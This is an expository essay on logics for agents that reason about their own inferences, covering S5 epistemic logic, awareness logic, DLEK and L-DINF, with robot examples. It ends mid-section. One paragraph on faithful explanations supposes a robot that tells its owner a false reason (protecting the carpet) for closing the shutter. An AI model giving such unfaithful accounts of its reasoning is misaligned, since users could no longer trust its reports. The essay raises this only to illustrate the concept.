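# Self-Aware, Transparent Logical Agents: What an Agent Can Infer About Its Own Reasoning

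## What it means for an agent to reason about its own inferences

A logical agent is a computer program, sometimes with a robot body, that stores its beliefs as sentences of a formal language and derives new sentences from them by explicit rules. Most research on such agents concerns reasoning about the outside world, such as where blocks are or whether a truck fits through a tunnel. Some researchers want an agent that can also reason about its own reasoning, so that it can work out which conclusions it can reach, how much computation they would take, and where its knowledge ends.

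Logicians call this ability introspection, and an agent that has it is "self-aware" in a narrow, technical sense. Bolander (2003), in *Logical Theories for Agent Introspection*, adopts John McCarthy's definition, that a machine "introspects when it comes to have beliefs about its own mental state". In Bolander's examples, an agent may believe that it does not know the way to a certain Danish town, that some of its beliefs are false, or that it knows too little about a problem to solve it. A program meets this definition if it keeps sentences about its own beliefs and has rules for reasoning with them, even if it feels nothing.

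Suppose, for example, that a household robot closes the living-room shutter on a hot afternoon. Its memory contains four facts: sun through the window heats the room, a closed shutter keeps the sun out, the tomato seedlings on the sill get all their light through that window, and seedlings without light wilt. The owner comes home and asks why the robot closed the shutter and whether it could have worked out that the seedlings would suffer.

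A proper answer draws on four separate matters:

- **What the robot believed.** It believed that the sun was out and the room was warming up.
- **What followed from its beliefs.** The harm to the seedlings did follow, since every premise sat in memory, whether or not the robot ever put the premises together.
- **What the robot could infer with its resources.** If the conclusion lay two steps away, the robot had time to reach it. If it lay two million steps away, probably not.
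- **What the robot can tell about any of this.** To reply "yes, in two steps, but I never took them", the robot needs some representation of its own beliefs and inferences.

The standard logic of knowledge treats an agent as believing everything that follows from its beliefs, ignores the resources that reasoning requires, and assumes the agent has complete self-knowledge without having to infer it. It is still the place to start because later systems are mostly attempts to fix these problems.

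### Knowledge as truth in every possible world

The standard approach, which goes back to Jaakko Hintikka's 1962 book *Knowledge and Belief*, holds that an agent knows something when its information rules out every alternative. To describe an agent, a logician lists the possible worlds, which are complete ways things could be, marks what is true in each, and links any two worlds the agent cannot tell apart. The agent knows φ in a world w, written Kφ, if and only if φ is true in w and in every world linked to w. *Epistemic Logic* (2019), in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, gives this rule.

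Three worlds are enough for the robot. Let p stand for "the shutter is closed" and q for "the sun is shining". The robot closes the shutter whenever the sun comes out, so an open shutter in sunshine never occurs, which leaves these:

- w1: the shutter is closed and the sun is shining (p, q)
- w2: the shutter is closed and the sky is overcast (p, not q)
- w3: the shutter is open and the sky is overcast (not p, not q)

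The robot always senses the shutter's position, but its camera cannot see the sky when the shutter is closed. It therefore cannot tell w1 from w2, though it can tell either from w3. Suppose w1 is the actual world. Then Kp holds, because p is true in both w1 and w2, and Kq fails, because q is false in w2. KKp also holds, because Kp is true in both worlds, so the robot knows that it knows the shutter is closed. K¬Kq holds too, so the robot knows that it does not know whether the sun is shining. These last two results follow from the links between worlds, and the robot needs no separate machinery for inspecting itself.

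If a link means "cannot tell apart", then every world has a link to itself, links run in both directions, and a chain of links from w to v to u implies a link from w to u. The principles that hold in all models of this kind make up the logic S5:

| Principle | In symbols | In words |
|---|---|---|
| Closure under implication | K(φ → ψ) → (Kφ → Kψ) | An agent that knows an implication and its first half also knows its second half |
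| Truth | Kφ → φ | What an agent knows is true |
| Positive introspection | Kφ → KKφ | An agent that knows something knows that it knows it |
| Negative introspection | ¬Kφ → K¬Kφ | An agent that does not know something knows that it does not |
| Necessitation | If φ is a theorem, so is Kφ | An agent knows every theorem of the logic |

Some of these principles are easier to give up than others. The truth principle depends on each world's link to itself, and the two introspection principles depend on how links combine, so a logician can reject any of the three by relaxing the corresponding condition on the links. Closure and necessitation hold whatever the links are, so anyone who models knowledge with possible worlds in this way has to accept both.

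### Omniscience and free self-knowledge

Those two principles imply logical omniscience, the unrealistic property of believing every logical consequence of one's beliefs. Suppose ψ follows from φ, so that φ → ψ is a theorem. By necessitation, the agent knows φ → ψ, so by closure, if it knows φ, it also knows ψ. On this account, the robot already knew about the seedlings. The length of the proof makes no difference, so an agent that knows the axioms of arithmetic knows every theorem that follows from them, and one that knows the rules of chess knows whether White can force a win.

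The standard logic treats an agent as having already made every inference it can, and complaints about this began early. *Towards Tractable Inference for Resource-Bounded Agents* (Klassen, McIlraith and Levesque, 2015) collects several, including Hocutt's remark from 1972 that real people are "logically obtuse". The most damaging comes from Robert Stalnaker, who wrote in 1991 that any kind of computation is "unintelligible as an activity of a deductively omniscient agent". Such an agent already has every conclusion, so it has nothing left to compute. The standard logic therefore cannot be used to study which inferences an agent can make.

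The self-knowledge is just as unrealistic. Bolander describes a robot that knows the positions of three blocks. Someone adds a striped block and asks the robot to put it on top of the dotted one. The robot should ask where the striped block is, but first it has to search its memory and find nothing about a striped block. Negative introspection assumes the robot knows this without searching. That assumption is even less realistic if "knowing φ" covers everything that follows from memory, because the robot would then have to establish that no proof of φ exists to know that it does not know φ. No general procedure can do this for first-order logic, the ordinary logic of "all" and "some".

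Philosophers have disputed the introspection principles on other grounds. Hintikka accepted the positive one and rejected the negative one. In his view, a state in which the agent has learned more is an alternative to its present state, but not vice versa. Timothy Williamson argued against positive introspection by considering inexact observation. If a thermometer is accurate only to within a degree, then knowing that the room is below 30 degrees requires a safety margin. Knowing that one knows it requires a further margin, and after enough layers the margins use up the gap between the room's temperature and 30 degrees.

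Negative introspection also implies that an agent can never wrongly believe it knows something, provided that it believes whatever it knows and its beliefs are consistent. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy credits this result to Voorbraak (1993). Suppose such an agent wrongly believes it knows φ. Since it does not know φ, negative introspection implies that it knows it does not, and so it believes it does not. Its beliefs are then inconsistent, which contradicts the assumption. Few people would claim to be free of this kind of error, and a designer should not assume that a robot is.

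Much work in computer science took the introspection principles for granted, partly because they make no difference for many purposes. *When Do Introspection Axioms Matter for Multi-Agent Epistemic Reasoning?* (Ding, Holliday and Zhang, 2019) studies sentences in which no agent's belief operator applies directly to another of its own. These include "Ann believes that Bob believes that Ann believes p" but not "Ann believes that Ann believes p." The paper proves that adding both introspection principles to the basic logic of belief yields no new theorems of this kind, though the result fails for knowledge, where the truth principle holds. Researchers who cared only about what agents believe about each other therefore had little reason to worry about the principles. But the theorem does not cover the sentences needed to describe an agent that reasons about its own inferences.

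### Implicit belief, explicit belief and awareness

One way to handle logical omniscience is to keep the logic and change what K means. Hintikka had already mentioned, without favouring it, a reading in which K marks what follows from an agent's knowledge rather than the knowledge itself. Levesque (1984), in *A Logic of Implicit and Explicit Belief*, built on this idea and gave the two notions separate operators. Explicit belief is the smaller set of things the agent actually holds, while implicit belief includes all their consequences, so omniscience applies to implicit belief by design.

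Levesque replaced complete worlds with situations, which may be partial or even incoherent, so that an agent need not explicitly believe every consequence of its explicit beliefs. Since a situation may leave q undecided, an agent can explicitly believe p without explicitly believing "q or not q". Since a situation may support both p and its negation, an agent can explicitly believe p and p → q without explicitly believing q. This second case is strange because the agent misses an easy conclusion by entertaining a contradiction, whereas reasoners usually miss a conclusion because they have not yet worked it out.

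Authors draw the line between explicit and implicit in different places. Bolander counts the axioms of the agent's knowledge base as explicit and its other theorems as implicit. Lorini and Romero, in *Decision Procedures for Epistemic Logic Exploiting Belief Bases*, count whatever the agent's belief base contains as explicit and whatever can be deduced from it as implicit. A stricter division is more useful for an agent with limited attention. An explicit belief, written Bφ, is one that the agent currently holds in working memory and can use as a premise. Background knowledge, written Kφ, is what follows from its long-term memory, idealised as closed under logical consequence. When the robot reached for the shutter, its belief about the warm room was explicit, and the fate of the seedlings was background knowledge. K can keep its S5 principles because it no longer represents what the agent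 can use immediately.

Fagin and Halpern (1985), in *Belief, Awareness, and Limited Reasoning*, took a simpler route. Their awareness logic keeps ordinary possible worlds and adds, for each world, a set of sentences of which the agent is aware. An explicit belief is then an implicit belief of which the agent is aware:

Bφ if and only if Kφ and Aφ

where Aφ means that φ belongs to the awareness set. The robot implicitly believes that the seedlings will wilt. If that sentence is not in its awareness set, it has no explicit belief about the matter, and the owner has an explanation for the wilted plants.

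This definition can block every form of omniscience because the awareness set can be any set of sentences. But reasonable restrictions on the set can bring some omniscience back. Suppose an agent that is aware of a sentence is also aware of its parts, and that it explicitly believes p and p → q. It is aware of p → q, and therefore of q. It also implicitly believes q, because implicit belief is closed under consequence. It therefore explicitly believes q, so its explicit beliefs are again closed under implication.

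It is also unclear what awareness means. Elliott (2018), in *Unawareness and Implicit Belief*, finds four notions of it in Fagin and Halpern's work: being able to entertain a thought, consciously attending to it, having considered it in one's reasoning, and being able to derive it within a given time. An agent can easily have one without another. For example, the robot has the vocabulary to represent wilting seedlings, which is enough for the weakest sense, even if it never attends to them. Song (2022) removes some of the arbitrariness by computing awareness from the agent's belief base, so a modeller no longer has to stipulate it sentence by sentence.

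### The missing steps

Defining explicit belief as implicit belief plus awareness gives the wrong answer in some ordinary cases, whatever awareness means. Giordani, in *A suitable semantics for implicit and explicit belief*, describes someone who accepts the axioms of arithmetic and is trying to find out whether a certain sentence, which is in fact provable, can be proved from them. She is aware of the sentence because she is working on it, and it follows from what she believes. By the definition, she already explicitly believes it, even though she hasn't yet found out whether it is provable. According to Giordani, she still has to perform an inference.

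Giordani's other case is Gottlob Frege, who believed his Basic Law V until Bertrand Russell showed that it leads to a contradiction. A law that implies a contradiction is false in every possible world, so an agent whose implicit beliefs are consistent cannot implicitly believe it. Such an agent therefore cannot explicitly believe it either, which means that on this account Frege never believed Basic Law V.

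Kubono and Tojo (2025), in *A Representation of Explicit Knowledge and Epistemic Indistinguishability*, describe two students who are asked on a geometry exam whether a certain angle measures 30 degrees. The proof needs three facts about triangles, and both students have learned all three. One has them all in mind. The other does not think of the rule that an exterior angle equals the sum of the two opposite interior angles, so she gets stuck halfway and cannot answer. Awareness logic still counts her as explicitly knowing that the angle is 30 degrees, because she knows it implicitly, as a consequence of what she has learned, and the wording of the question makes her aware of it.

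Kubono and Tojo repair the definition by treating worlds as indistinguishable to a student when they differ only in things she is unaware of. The stuck student is unaware of an intermediate result, so she cannot tell the actual world from one in which that result fails. From that second world, she cannot rule out a world in which the angle is not 30 degrees, so she does not explicitly know the answer. This definition gives the right verdict, but it describes the students only after they have stopped thinking. Kubono and Tojo say that they do not model how anyone becomes aware of something through reasoning, and they set aside the case of a chess player who knows the rules perfectly but overlooks a checkmate.

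All of these logics share that omission. Each divides sentences into those the agent explicitly believes at a given moment and those it does not. None represents the robot applying a rule to two beliefs to derive a third, so none can express that the conclusion about the seedlings was two inference steps away, or that the robot had time for only one step.

Klassen and colleagues come closer by measuring effort. In their logic, a sentence belongs to level k if the agent can confirm it with at most k units of effort, where effort is roughly how deeply the agent reasons by cases. Suppose the robot believes that the window or the balcony door is open, and that if either is open the room will cool. At level 0 it does not conclude that the room will cool. At level 1 it can reach that conclusion by considering both possibilities for the window. If the window is open, the room will cool. If the window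 is not open, the door must be, so the room will still cool. This improves on a single yes-or-no notion of explicit belief. But the operators for the levels apply only to sentences about the world, so the agent can have no beliefs about how much effort a conclusion would take. In the logic DLEK, by contrast, an agent forms explicit beliefs through mental actions, which are single steps such as perceiving something or drawing one inference.

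### Transparent to whom?

"The seedlings will wilt" is a statement about the world, while "The robot can infer in two steps that the seedlings will wilt" is a statement about the robot's reasoning. One can be true while the other is false. If a neighbour opens the shutter in the evening, the seedlings survive, but the robot could still have inferred from what it had in memory that they would wilt. When the owner asks what the robot could have worked out, the answer has to be a statement about its reasoning.

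Bolander distinguishes an external view of a logical theory, on which people use it to describe an agent, from an internal view, on which the agent itself uses the theory to reason. McCarthy's thermostat illustrates the external view. An engineer may find it convenient to say that a thermostat knows the heating must come on when the room gets too cold, but the thermostat contains no such sentence. The three-world model of the shutter was also an external description. It described the robot as knowing of its own ignorance, but did not require the robot's memory to contain any sentence about the robot.

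An agent is transparent to itself only if it can represent and reason about its own inferences. How much it can represent depends on its language. If knowledge is expressed by an operator K that attaches to one sentence at a time, the agent can express that it does not know the sun is shining, but it cannot generalise over its beliefs to express, for instance, that some of them are false. Bolander therefore treats knowledge and belief as predicates that apply to the names of sentences, which allows an agent to talk about all its beliefs at once. However, the agent can then also form sentences that refer to themselves, such as "The agent does not know this sentence", and careless reasoning about them leads to contradiction. Löb's theorem sets related limits on what a consistent reasoner can prove about itself.

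Transparency to users is a different property. An agent is transparent to users if they can see its actual reasons for an action in a form they understand. The thermostat is very transparent in this sense, since anyone can learn in a minute why it switched the heating on, although it represents nothing about itself. A theorem prover that reasons about its own proofs may be much less transparent if it can show users only forty pages of formulas.

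An explanation should also be faithful, meaning that it reports the reasoning that produced the action. An explanation can be easy to understand without being faithful. Suppose the robot tells the owner that it closed the shutter to keep the carpet from fading, when it actually applied a rule about the room's temperature and the carpet played no part. The owner would understand this explanation and might be pleased with it, even though it misreports the robot's reasoning. An agent that records its own inference steps can base a faithful explanation on that record. Logic alone cannot settle whether the owner can follow the explanation or should trust the robot more after hearing it.

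## Beliefs formed one inference at a time: the logic DLEK

DLEK, the Dynamic Logic of Explicit Beliefs and Knowledge, treats an inference as an event that changes what an agent believes. *A Logical Theory of Belief Dynamics for Resource-Bounded Agents* (Balbiani, Fernández-Duque and Lorini, 2016) presents it as a logic for agents that need time to draw conclusions. A DLEK formula can describe what an agent explicitly believes now and what it would believe after one more inference, which awareness logic cannot do.

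### Two memories and four mental actions

DLEK's account of the mind comes from psychology and from computer models of human thought such as Soar. An agent uses background knowledge from long-term memory to form new beliefs from the explicit ones in working memory. In one of the paper's examples, someone sees smoke coming from a window, which puts a belief about smoke into her working memory. She retrieves from long-term memory the fact that smoke from a window means fire inside, and infers from the two that the house is on fire.

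DLEK has four mental actions:

- **Perceiving**, written +φ, adds a belief in φ.
- **Forgetting**, written −φ, removes it.
- **Inferring**, written ⊢(φ,ψ), adds a belief in ψ if the agent explicitly believes φ and has background knowledge that φ implies ψ.
- **Conjoining**, written ∩(φ,ψ), adds a belief in "φ and ψ" if the agent explicitly believes each of them separately.

If α is one of these actions, the formula [α]φ means that φ holds after α. The actions are public, so all agents perform them together. The picture behind DLEK also includes a fifth process, storing a belief in long-term memory, but the logic omits it, so an agent's background knowledge never changes.

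DLEK was not the first logic to treat inference as an event. In 1997 Duc, in *Reasoning about Rational, but not Logically Omniscient Agents*, objected that the usual way of avoiding logical omniscience weakened the logic until the agent could no longer reason well. Duc preferred to keep the agent capable and describe what it knows after some course of thought. DLEK goes further by naming the individual steps. The most similar logic is the one Velázquez-Quesada (2013) built for reasoning steps in *Explicit and Implicit Knowledge in Neighbourhood Models*. Balbiani and colleagues use the same kind of model, but they separate explicit belief from background knowledge and supply axioms and a decision procedure, which the earlier logic lacked.

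### Explicit beliefs as sets of worlds

A DLEK model starts from the possible worlds of the standard logic. For each agent, an equivalence relation links the worlds that the agent cannot distinguish using its background knowledge. R(w) is the set of all worlds linked to w. As in S5, Kφ is true at w if and only if φ is true at every world in R(w).

Explicit belief needs a different definition to avoid closure under consequence. DLEK uses a neighbourhood function N, which assigns to each agent and each world a list of sets of worlds. Each set stands for one fact the agent believes. For example, a belief that a lamp is red appears on the list as the set of worlds in R(w) where the lamp is red. Bφ is true at w if and only if the list N(w) contains ‖φ‖, the set of worlds in R(w) where φ is true.

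The list can contain the sets for p and for p → q without containing the set for q, so the agent can fail to draw even this simple conclusion. DLEK allows this without the incoherent situations that Levesque's logic needs.

Two constraints tie the list to background knowledge. Constraint C1 requires every set on N(w) to lie inside R(w), so that explicit beliefs concern only situations the agent considers possible. Constraint C2 requires linked worlds to have the same list. An agent therefore has background knowledge of which explicit beliefs it has and which it lacks. DLEK thus keeps the automatic self-knowledge of the standard logic, but only in long-term memory.

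Each mental action edits the list and leaves the rest of the model alone:

| Action | Condition | Change to N(w) |
|---|---|---|
| +ψ | none | add ‖ψ‖ |
| −ψ | none | remove ‖ψ‖ |
| ⊢(ψ,χ) | Bψ and K(ψ → χ) | add ‖χ‖ |
| ∩(ψ,χ) | Bψ and Bχ | add ‖ψ ∧ χ‖ |

If the condition fails, nothing happens. Perception has no condition, so an agent can "perceive" ψ even when ψ is false, such as a red lamp when the lamp is green. An explicit belief in DLEK may therefore be false, and it need not be part of the agent's background knowledge. In awareness logic, by contrast, every explicit belief must also be an implicit one.

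### Anne, Bob and the coloured lamp

Balbiani and colleagues illustrate the logic with two care robots, Anne and Bob. The person they look after signals with a lamp. Red (r) means she needs help (h), and green (g) means she is resting and does not want anyone to bother her (b). Anne knows the whole code, but Bob knows only that red means help. Both robots know this half of the code, know that they both know it, and so on.

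The lamp is never red and green at once, and the person never needs help while she rests. That leaves nine worlds:

| | She needs help (h) | She is resting (b) | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Lamp red (r)** | w1 | w9 | w8 |
| **Lamp green (g)** | w7 | w3 | w6 |
| **Lamp off** | w2 | w4 | w5 |

Let w1 be the actual world. Anne's background knowledge rules out a red lamp without a need for help (w8 and w9) and a green lamp without rest (w6 and w7), so she considers w1 to w5 possible. Bob can rule out only w8 and w9, so he considers w1 to w7 possible. Neither robot has any explicit beliefs yet.

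The person switches on the red light, and both robots perceive it. Among the worlds each robot considers possible, the lamp is red only in w1, so the set {w1} is added to both lists. Both robots now believe that the lamp is red, but neither believes that the person needs help. For Anne, that belief would be the set {w1, w2}, which is not on her list. Although the person needs help in w1, having {w1} on the list is not enough, because the clause for B requires the exact set.

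Next they perform the inference ⊢(r,h). Both believe r and have background knowledge that r implies h, so the condition holds. Anne's list gains {w1, w2} and Bob's gains {w1, w2, w7}. Now both believe that she needs help.

The result is different when both robots perceive a green lamp and then try the inference ⊢(g,b). Anne's list gains {w3} and then {w3, w4}, so she believes that the person is resting. Bob's list gains {w3, w6, w7}. In w6 and w7, which he considers possible, the lamp is green but the person is not resting. He therefore lacks the background knowledge that green implies rest, and the inference has no effect on him. Perceiving the green lamp again would not teach him what it means, because perceiving changes only his list, not the worlds he considers possible.

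Someone could tell Bob the rule, though. If he perceives "if the lamp is green, she is resting", his list gains {w1, w2, w3, w4, w5}. He can conjoin this with his belief that the lamp is green, which gives {w3}, and then infer that she is resting. For the last step he only needs to know that "g, and if g then b" implies b, which every agent knows because it is a logical truth. Balbiani and colleagues prove more generally that an agent that explicitly believes φ and φ → ψ can always reach ψ by conjoining and then inferring, provided φ and ψ contain no operators for belief, knowledge or action. However, Bob holds his new rule only in working memory, so he could forget it. Balbiani and colleagues suggest a future storage action that would delete the worlds where a believed sentence is false. For Bob those are w6 and w7, and without them he would know as much of the code as Anne.

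### Perceiving what one does not believe

An agent that perceives a plain sentence always comes to believe it. This can fail for sentences about the agent's own beliefs. The standard example, "p, and I do not believe p," resembles a puzzle of G. E. Moore's.

Suppose that Anne has no explicit beliefs and perceives "the lamp is red, and Anne does not believe that it is red." Among the worlds she considers possible, the sentence is true at that moment only in w1, so {w1} goes onto her list. But {w1} is also the set for "the lamp is red", so she now believes that the lamp is red, and by C2 she believes it in every world she considers possible. The second half of the sentence is now false in all of those worlds, so the set for the whole sentence is empty. The empty set is not on her list, so she does not believe the sentence she perceived.

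All four actions are therefore guaranteed to have their expected effects only for plain sentences. An agent that reasons about its own inferences needs sentences that are not plain, and for these a designer has to check case by case what an action does.

### Translating the actions away

Reduction axioms make that check mechanical. Each one equates a formula about the situation after an action with a formula about the situation before it. Some are simple. An action never changes facts about the world, so [α]p is equivalent to p, and [α]Kφ is equivalent to K[α]φ. The axiom for inference is longer:

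[⊢(φ,ψ)]Bχ ↔ B[⊢(φ,ψ)]χ ∨ (Bφ ∧ K(φ → ψ) ∧ K([⊢(φ,ψ)]χ ↔ ψ))

After an agent tries to infer ψ from φ, it believes χ if and only if either the set for χ was already on its list, or the inference succeeded and χ is equivalent to ψ given what the agent knows.

For Anne and the red lamp, φ is r, while ψ and χ are both h. Since h is a plain fact, [⊢(r,h)]h is just h, and the last part of the axiom becomes K(h ↔ h), which is always true. What remains is:

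[⊢(r,h)]Bh ↔ Bh ∨ (Br ∧ K(r → h))

No action is left on the right-hand side. If the robots first perceive red, the axiom for perception guarantees Br, and the whole sequence reduces further:

[+r][⊢(r,h)]Bh ↔ Bh ∨ K(r → h)

After a robot perceives red and makes the inference, it believes that she needs help if and only if it already believed this or knows the red half of the code. The corresponding formula for green is Bb ∨ K(g → b), which is true of Anne and false of Bob.

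The 2016 paper misprints the forgetting axiom, joining its two conditions with "or" where the definition of forgetting requires "and". With "or", an agent could go on believing a sentence it has just forgotten.

Applying the axioms from the inside out turns any DLEK formula into an equivalent formula of LEK, the static part of the logic, which has B and K but no actions. Balbiani and colleagues first prove that LEK is strongly complete, meaning that whatever follows from a set of premises in all models can be derived from them. Their proof uses the S5 axioms for K and two axioms that link K to B. The first is Bφ → KBφ. By the second, (Bφ ∧ K(φ ↔ ψ)) → Bψ, an agent believes any sentence it knows to be equivalent to one of its beliefs. Strong completeness for DLEK then follows by translation.

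To check that an agent's specification does not contradict itself, a designer must decide whether a formula is satisfiable, that is, true somewhere in some model. For LEK with one agent, this problem is NP-complete, as it is for ordinary propositional logic. The proof shows that a satisfiable formula always has a small model. It is enough to keep the actual world, one counterexample for each thing the agent does not know, and one world for each pair of a believed and a disbelieved sentence, to tell the two apart. With two or more agents, the problem is PSPACE-complete, so an algorithm can solve it with memory that grows only polynomially with the length of the formula. The problem is also PSPACE-complete for the standard logic of knowledge for several agents, so adding explicit beliefs does not move it to a harder class.

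DLEK itself is decidable, since one can translate a formula and test the result, but the translation can be enormous. In the axiom for inference, [⊢(φ,ψ)]χ appears twice on the right-hand side, so each belief operator nested inside another doubles the number of copies, and ten of them produce 1,024. The logic's creators thought a better method must exist and conjectured that DLEK is in PSPACE too.

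The conjecture still appears to be open. The abstract of the journal version, *The dynamics of epistemic attitudes in resource-bounded agents* (Lorini, Balbiani and Fernández-Duque, 2019), mentions complexity results but gives no bound for DLEK. *A Temporal Module for Logical Frameworks* (Pitoni and Costantini, 2019) adds time to DLEK and reports that the complexity stays the same, also without giving a bound. The mathematics portal MaRDI lists ten later works that cite the journal article, and none of their titles announces a result for DLEK. This is weak evidence, since a paper on another topic could contain a proof.

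### How much fits into one step

DLEK can express that the household robot would believe the seedlings will wilt after a certain inference, but it is a poor measure of how much work that conclusion takes. The robot believes that the shutter is closed. Using its long-term memory, it could conclude that the seedlings get no light, and then that they will wilt. But background knowledge is closed under consequence, so it already contains "if the shutter is closed, the seedlings will wilt", and the robot can reach the conclusion in one inference. It could do so even if the chain had two million steps. DLEK accounts for when a conclusion enters working memory but leaves out the work of searching long-term memory.

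Pitoni and Costantini describe long-term memory as a store of rules that the agent applies one at a time. This sounds more like a real program, but their formal definition keeps the equivalence relation and, with it, the omniscient background knowledge. *The Effort of Reasoning* (Solaki 2022) changes the steps themselves, so that each action applies a particular inference rule and takes cognitive effort. Its models include impossible worlds, where a sentence can be true without its ordinary consequences being true, so the agent has to work for conclusions that a DLEK agent reaches at once.

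Representing beliefs as sets of worlds causes a second problem. Two sentences that are true in the same worlds of R(w) count as one belief, however different they look. Every theorem of the logic is true in all these worlds, so all theorems correspond to one set, R(w) itself. Balbiani and colleagues point out that an agent who perceives a trivial truth, such as "the lamp is red or it is not", thereby comes to believe every theorem. They offer this as a way to reproduce the necessitation rule through an action, but it also brings back omniscience. The agent immediately acquires all its background knowledge as explicit belief, which because of C2 includes the truth about which explicit beliefs it has.

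Lorini, one of DLEK's designers, later proposed a different foundation in *Rethinking Epistemic Logic with Belief Bases* (2018). He objects that models built on possible worlds are too far from the specification of an actual agent and do not explain where the worlds the agent considers possible come from. In his logic, an agent has a belief base, which is a set of formulas, and it explicitly believes φ only if φ itself is in the base. The worlds it considers possible are those that satisfy everything in the base. "The lamp is red" and "it is not the case that the lamp is not red" are therefore separate explicit beliefs, and explicitly believing a trivial truth does not commit the agent to any other explicit belief. Satisfiability for this logic is PSPACE-complete. The logic represents an agent's beliefs more realistically than DLEK does, but it has no mental actions, so it does not describe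 how the agent formed them.

DLEK's description of that process is incomplete because the model keeps no history. Suppose that Anne and Bob perceive red, infer that the person needs help, and then forget the colour of the lamp. Anne's list now contains only {w1, w2} and Bob's only {w1, w2, w7}. If they had instead perceived directly that the person needs help, perhaps because she called out, each would have the same list as in the first case. No DLEK formula evaluated afterwards can distinguish the two cases, so a robot that has to explain faithfully how it reached a belief needs a separate log of its actions.

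The model also doesn't remove old beliefs when new ones conflict with them. If Anne perceives red and later green, she believes both until she performs an explicit act of forgetting. Pitoni and Costantini address this by attaching time intervals to beliefs and adding an action that revises them. For example, an agent might believe that a door is open from time 1 to time 10 and then learn something that implies it is shut from 4 to 6. After the revision, the agent believes that the door is open from 1 to 3 and from 7 to 10.

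DLEK also assumes that the agent always has the resources for its next action. Its formulas describe the result of a given sequence of actions, but cannot express that a robot has enough energy for two inferences but not three. The language also has no operator for saying that some sequence within the agent's resources leads to a given belief. A designer has to pick a sequence and test it to find out whether Anne could work out that the person needs help.

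## The logic of "inferable": an agent that knows which inferences it can make

L-DINF, the "logic of inferable", extends DLEK with a list of the inferences that an agent has the resources to make and an operator for what it can achieve by making them. Costantini and Pitoni designed it in *Towards a Logic of “Inferable” for Self-Aware Transparent Logical Agents* (2020) for agents that can reason about which actions they can perform, by what chain of inferences, and in how many steps. The design draws on self-aware computing, a branch of engineering whose systems keep knowledge about their internal states and use it to adjust their behaviour.

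Unlike DLEK, L-DINF has a formula for whether the household robot could have worked out that the seedlings would suffer, which is what the owner asked. Getting the robot itself to believe that formula is much harder.

### Three kinds of inference

L-DINF keeps DLEK's models. Background knowledge K depends on the worlds the agent cannot tell apart, and explicit belief B depends on a list N of sets of worlds. The 2020 version describes a single agent with three mental actions, all inferences. The agent has no actions for perceiving or forgetting, so the list of beliefs can only grow.

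Readers who come from DLEK need to be careful with the notation, because ⊢ has changed its meaning:

| L-DINF action | Condition | Belief added | Counterpart in DLEK |
|---|---|---|---|
| ↓(φ,ψ) | Bφ and K(φ → ψ) | ψ | ⊢(φ,ψ) |
| ⊢(φ,ψ) | Bφ and B(φ → ψ) | ψ | no single action |
| ∩(φ,ψ) | Bφ and Bψ | φ ∧ ψ | ∩(φ,ψ) |

The downward arrow marks an inference that fetches its rule from long-term memory. In L-DINF, ⊢ uses only what is already in working memory.

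Bob, the care robot who knows only half of the lamp code, illustrates the difference. Suppose someone has told him that a green lamp means the person is resting, and he holds this rule in working memory but not in long-term memory. When the lamp turns green, ↓(g,b) has no effect on him because he lacks the background knowledge. But ⊢(g,b) works because he explicitly believes that the lamp is green and that green means rest.

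In DLEK, Bob needed two steps to reach the same conclusion, first conjoining and then inferring. The number of steps in a train of thought therefore depends partly on which actions count as single steps in the logic.

### What the agent has the resources to do

For each world w, an L-DINF model contains a list E(w) of the mental actions that the agent can execute at w. The formula exec(α) is true at w if and only if α is on that list. Executability concerns only resources, so an agent may be able to execute an inference whose premises it lacks. Performing that inference changes nothing.

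Constraint D1 requires E(w) and E(v) to be the same whenever the agent cannot tell w from v. The corresponding axiom is:

exec(α) → K exec(α)

Costantini and Pitoni explain D1 as meaning that an agent always knows which actions it can and cannot perform. But the modeller writes the list of actions the agent can perform, and D1 requires that list to be the same in every world the agent considers possible, so nothing in the model computes this knowledge. A real robot would have to check its battery, free memory and available time, and it could get the answer wrong. D1 also rules out a robot that is unsure whether it has enough power for an inference, because that robot would have to consider two worlds possible, one where the inference is executable and one where it is not.

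The list also never gets shorter. Each inference updates the agent's beliefs but doesn't change E, so an agent that can make an inference once can repeat it without limit. Costantini and Pitoni planned to add a budget to represent limited resources better.

The language has two further expressions for physical actions, such as closing the shutter. The formula do(close) stands for actually performing the action. L-DINF has no axioms for do. Costantini and Pitoni treat it as a "semantic attachment", Richard Weyhrauch's term for a procedure that connects the agent with its environment in a way that the logic does not describe. When the agent infers do(close), the motor runs and the agent records a belief that it has performed the action, possibly with a time stamp. The agent assumes that the action succeeded unless it perceives a failure, although the 2020 language has no action for perceiving.

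The formula can_do(close) lets the agent reason about closing the shutter before doing it. If the agent finds a sequence of inferences that ends in can_do(close), that sequence is also a plan. The agent can then make the corresponding inferences with do(close) in place of can_do(close), and the last one closes the shutter.

### Inferable in k steps

The operator ♦ means that some executable action makes a formula true:

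♦φ is true at w if and only if E(w) contains an action α such that φ is true at w after α

So ♦Bq means that the agent can come to believe q by making one inference. To count further steps, Costantini and Pitoni define ♦⁰φ as φ and ♦ᵏ⁺¹φ as ♦♦ᵏφ, so ♦ᵏBq means that the agent can infer q in k steps. The B is essential because an inference can change what the robot believes about the seedlings, but not the seedlings themselves.

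Let p stand for "the shutter is closed", q for "the seedlings are in the dark" and r for "the seedlings will wilt". The robot explicitly believes only p, and its background knowledge contains p → q and q → r. A DLEK agent could infer r directly from p, but in L-DINF the designer can exclude that inference from the executable actions. If ↓(p,q) and ↓(q,r) are the only executable actions, then ♦²Br is true and ♦Br is false, so the robot can infer that the seedlings will wilt, but it needs two steps to do so.

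This measures effort better than DLEK does, but only if the list is sensible. L-DINF has no rule for how small a step must be. If a designer puts ↓(p,r) on the list, the robot reaches r in one step, however long the chain of reasoning that step hides.

For plain facts, ♦ᵏ gives an upper limit on the steps needed. Repeating an inference changes nothing, so a robot that can reach r in two steps can also reach it in three. A designer has to write ♦²Br ∧ ¬♦Br to express that the robot can reach r in two steps but not in one.

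The language has no single formula for "inferable in some number of steps". Costantini and Pitoni say that the designer has to fix a maximum number, and their own axioms stop at three. A finite list of inferences about plain facts has a natural maximum. Each inference can add only one set to the list of beliefs, so an agent with m executable inferences can infer everything it can ever infer within m steps. A program can find all of these conclusions by trying every inference on the list repeatedly until a complete round adds nothing.

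### Able to infer it, but unaware of being able to

A model with three worlds shows where an L-DINF agent keeps its knowledge of its own abilities. The letters p and q have the same meanings as before:

| World | Shutter closed (p) | Seedlings in the dark (q) | Situation |
|---|---|---|---|
| w1 | yes | yes | the shutter blocks the light |
| w2 | no | yes | the shutter is open at night |
| w3 | no | no | the shutter is open in daylight |

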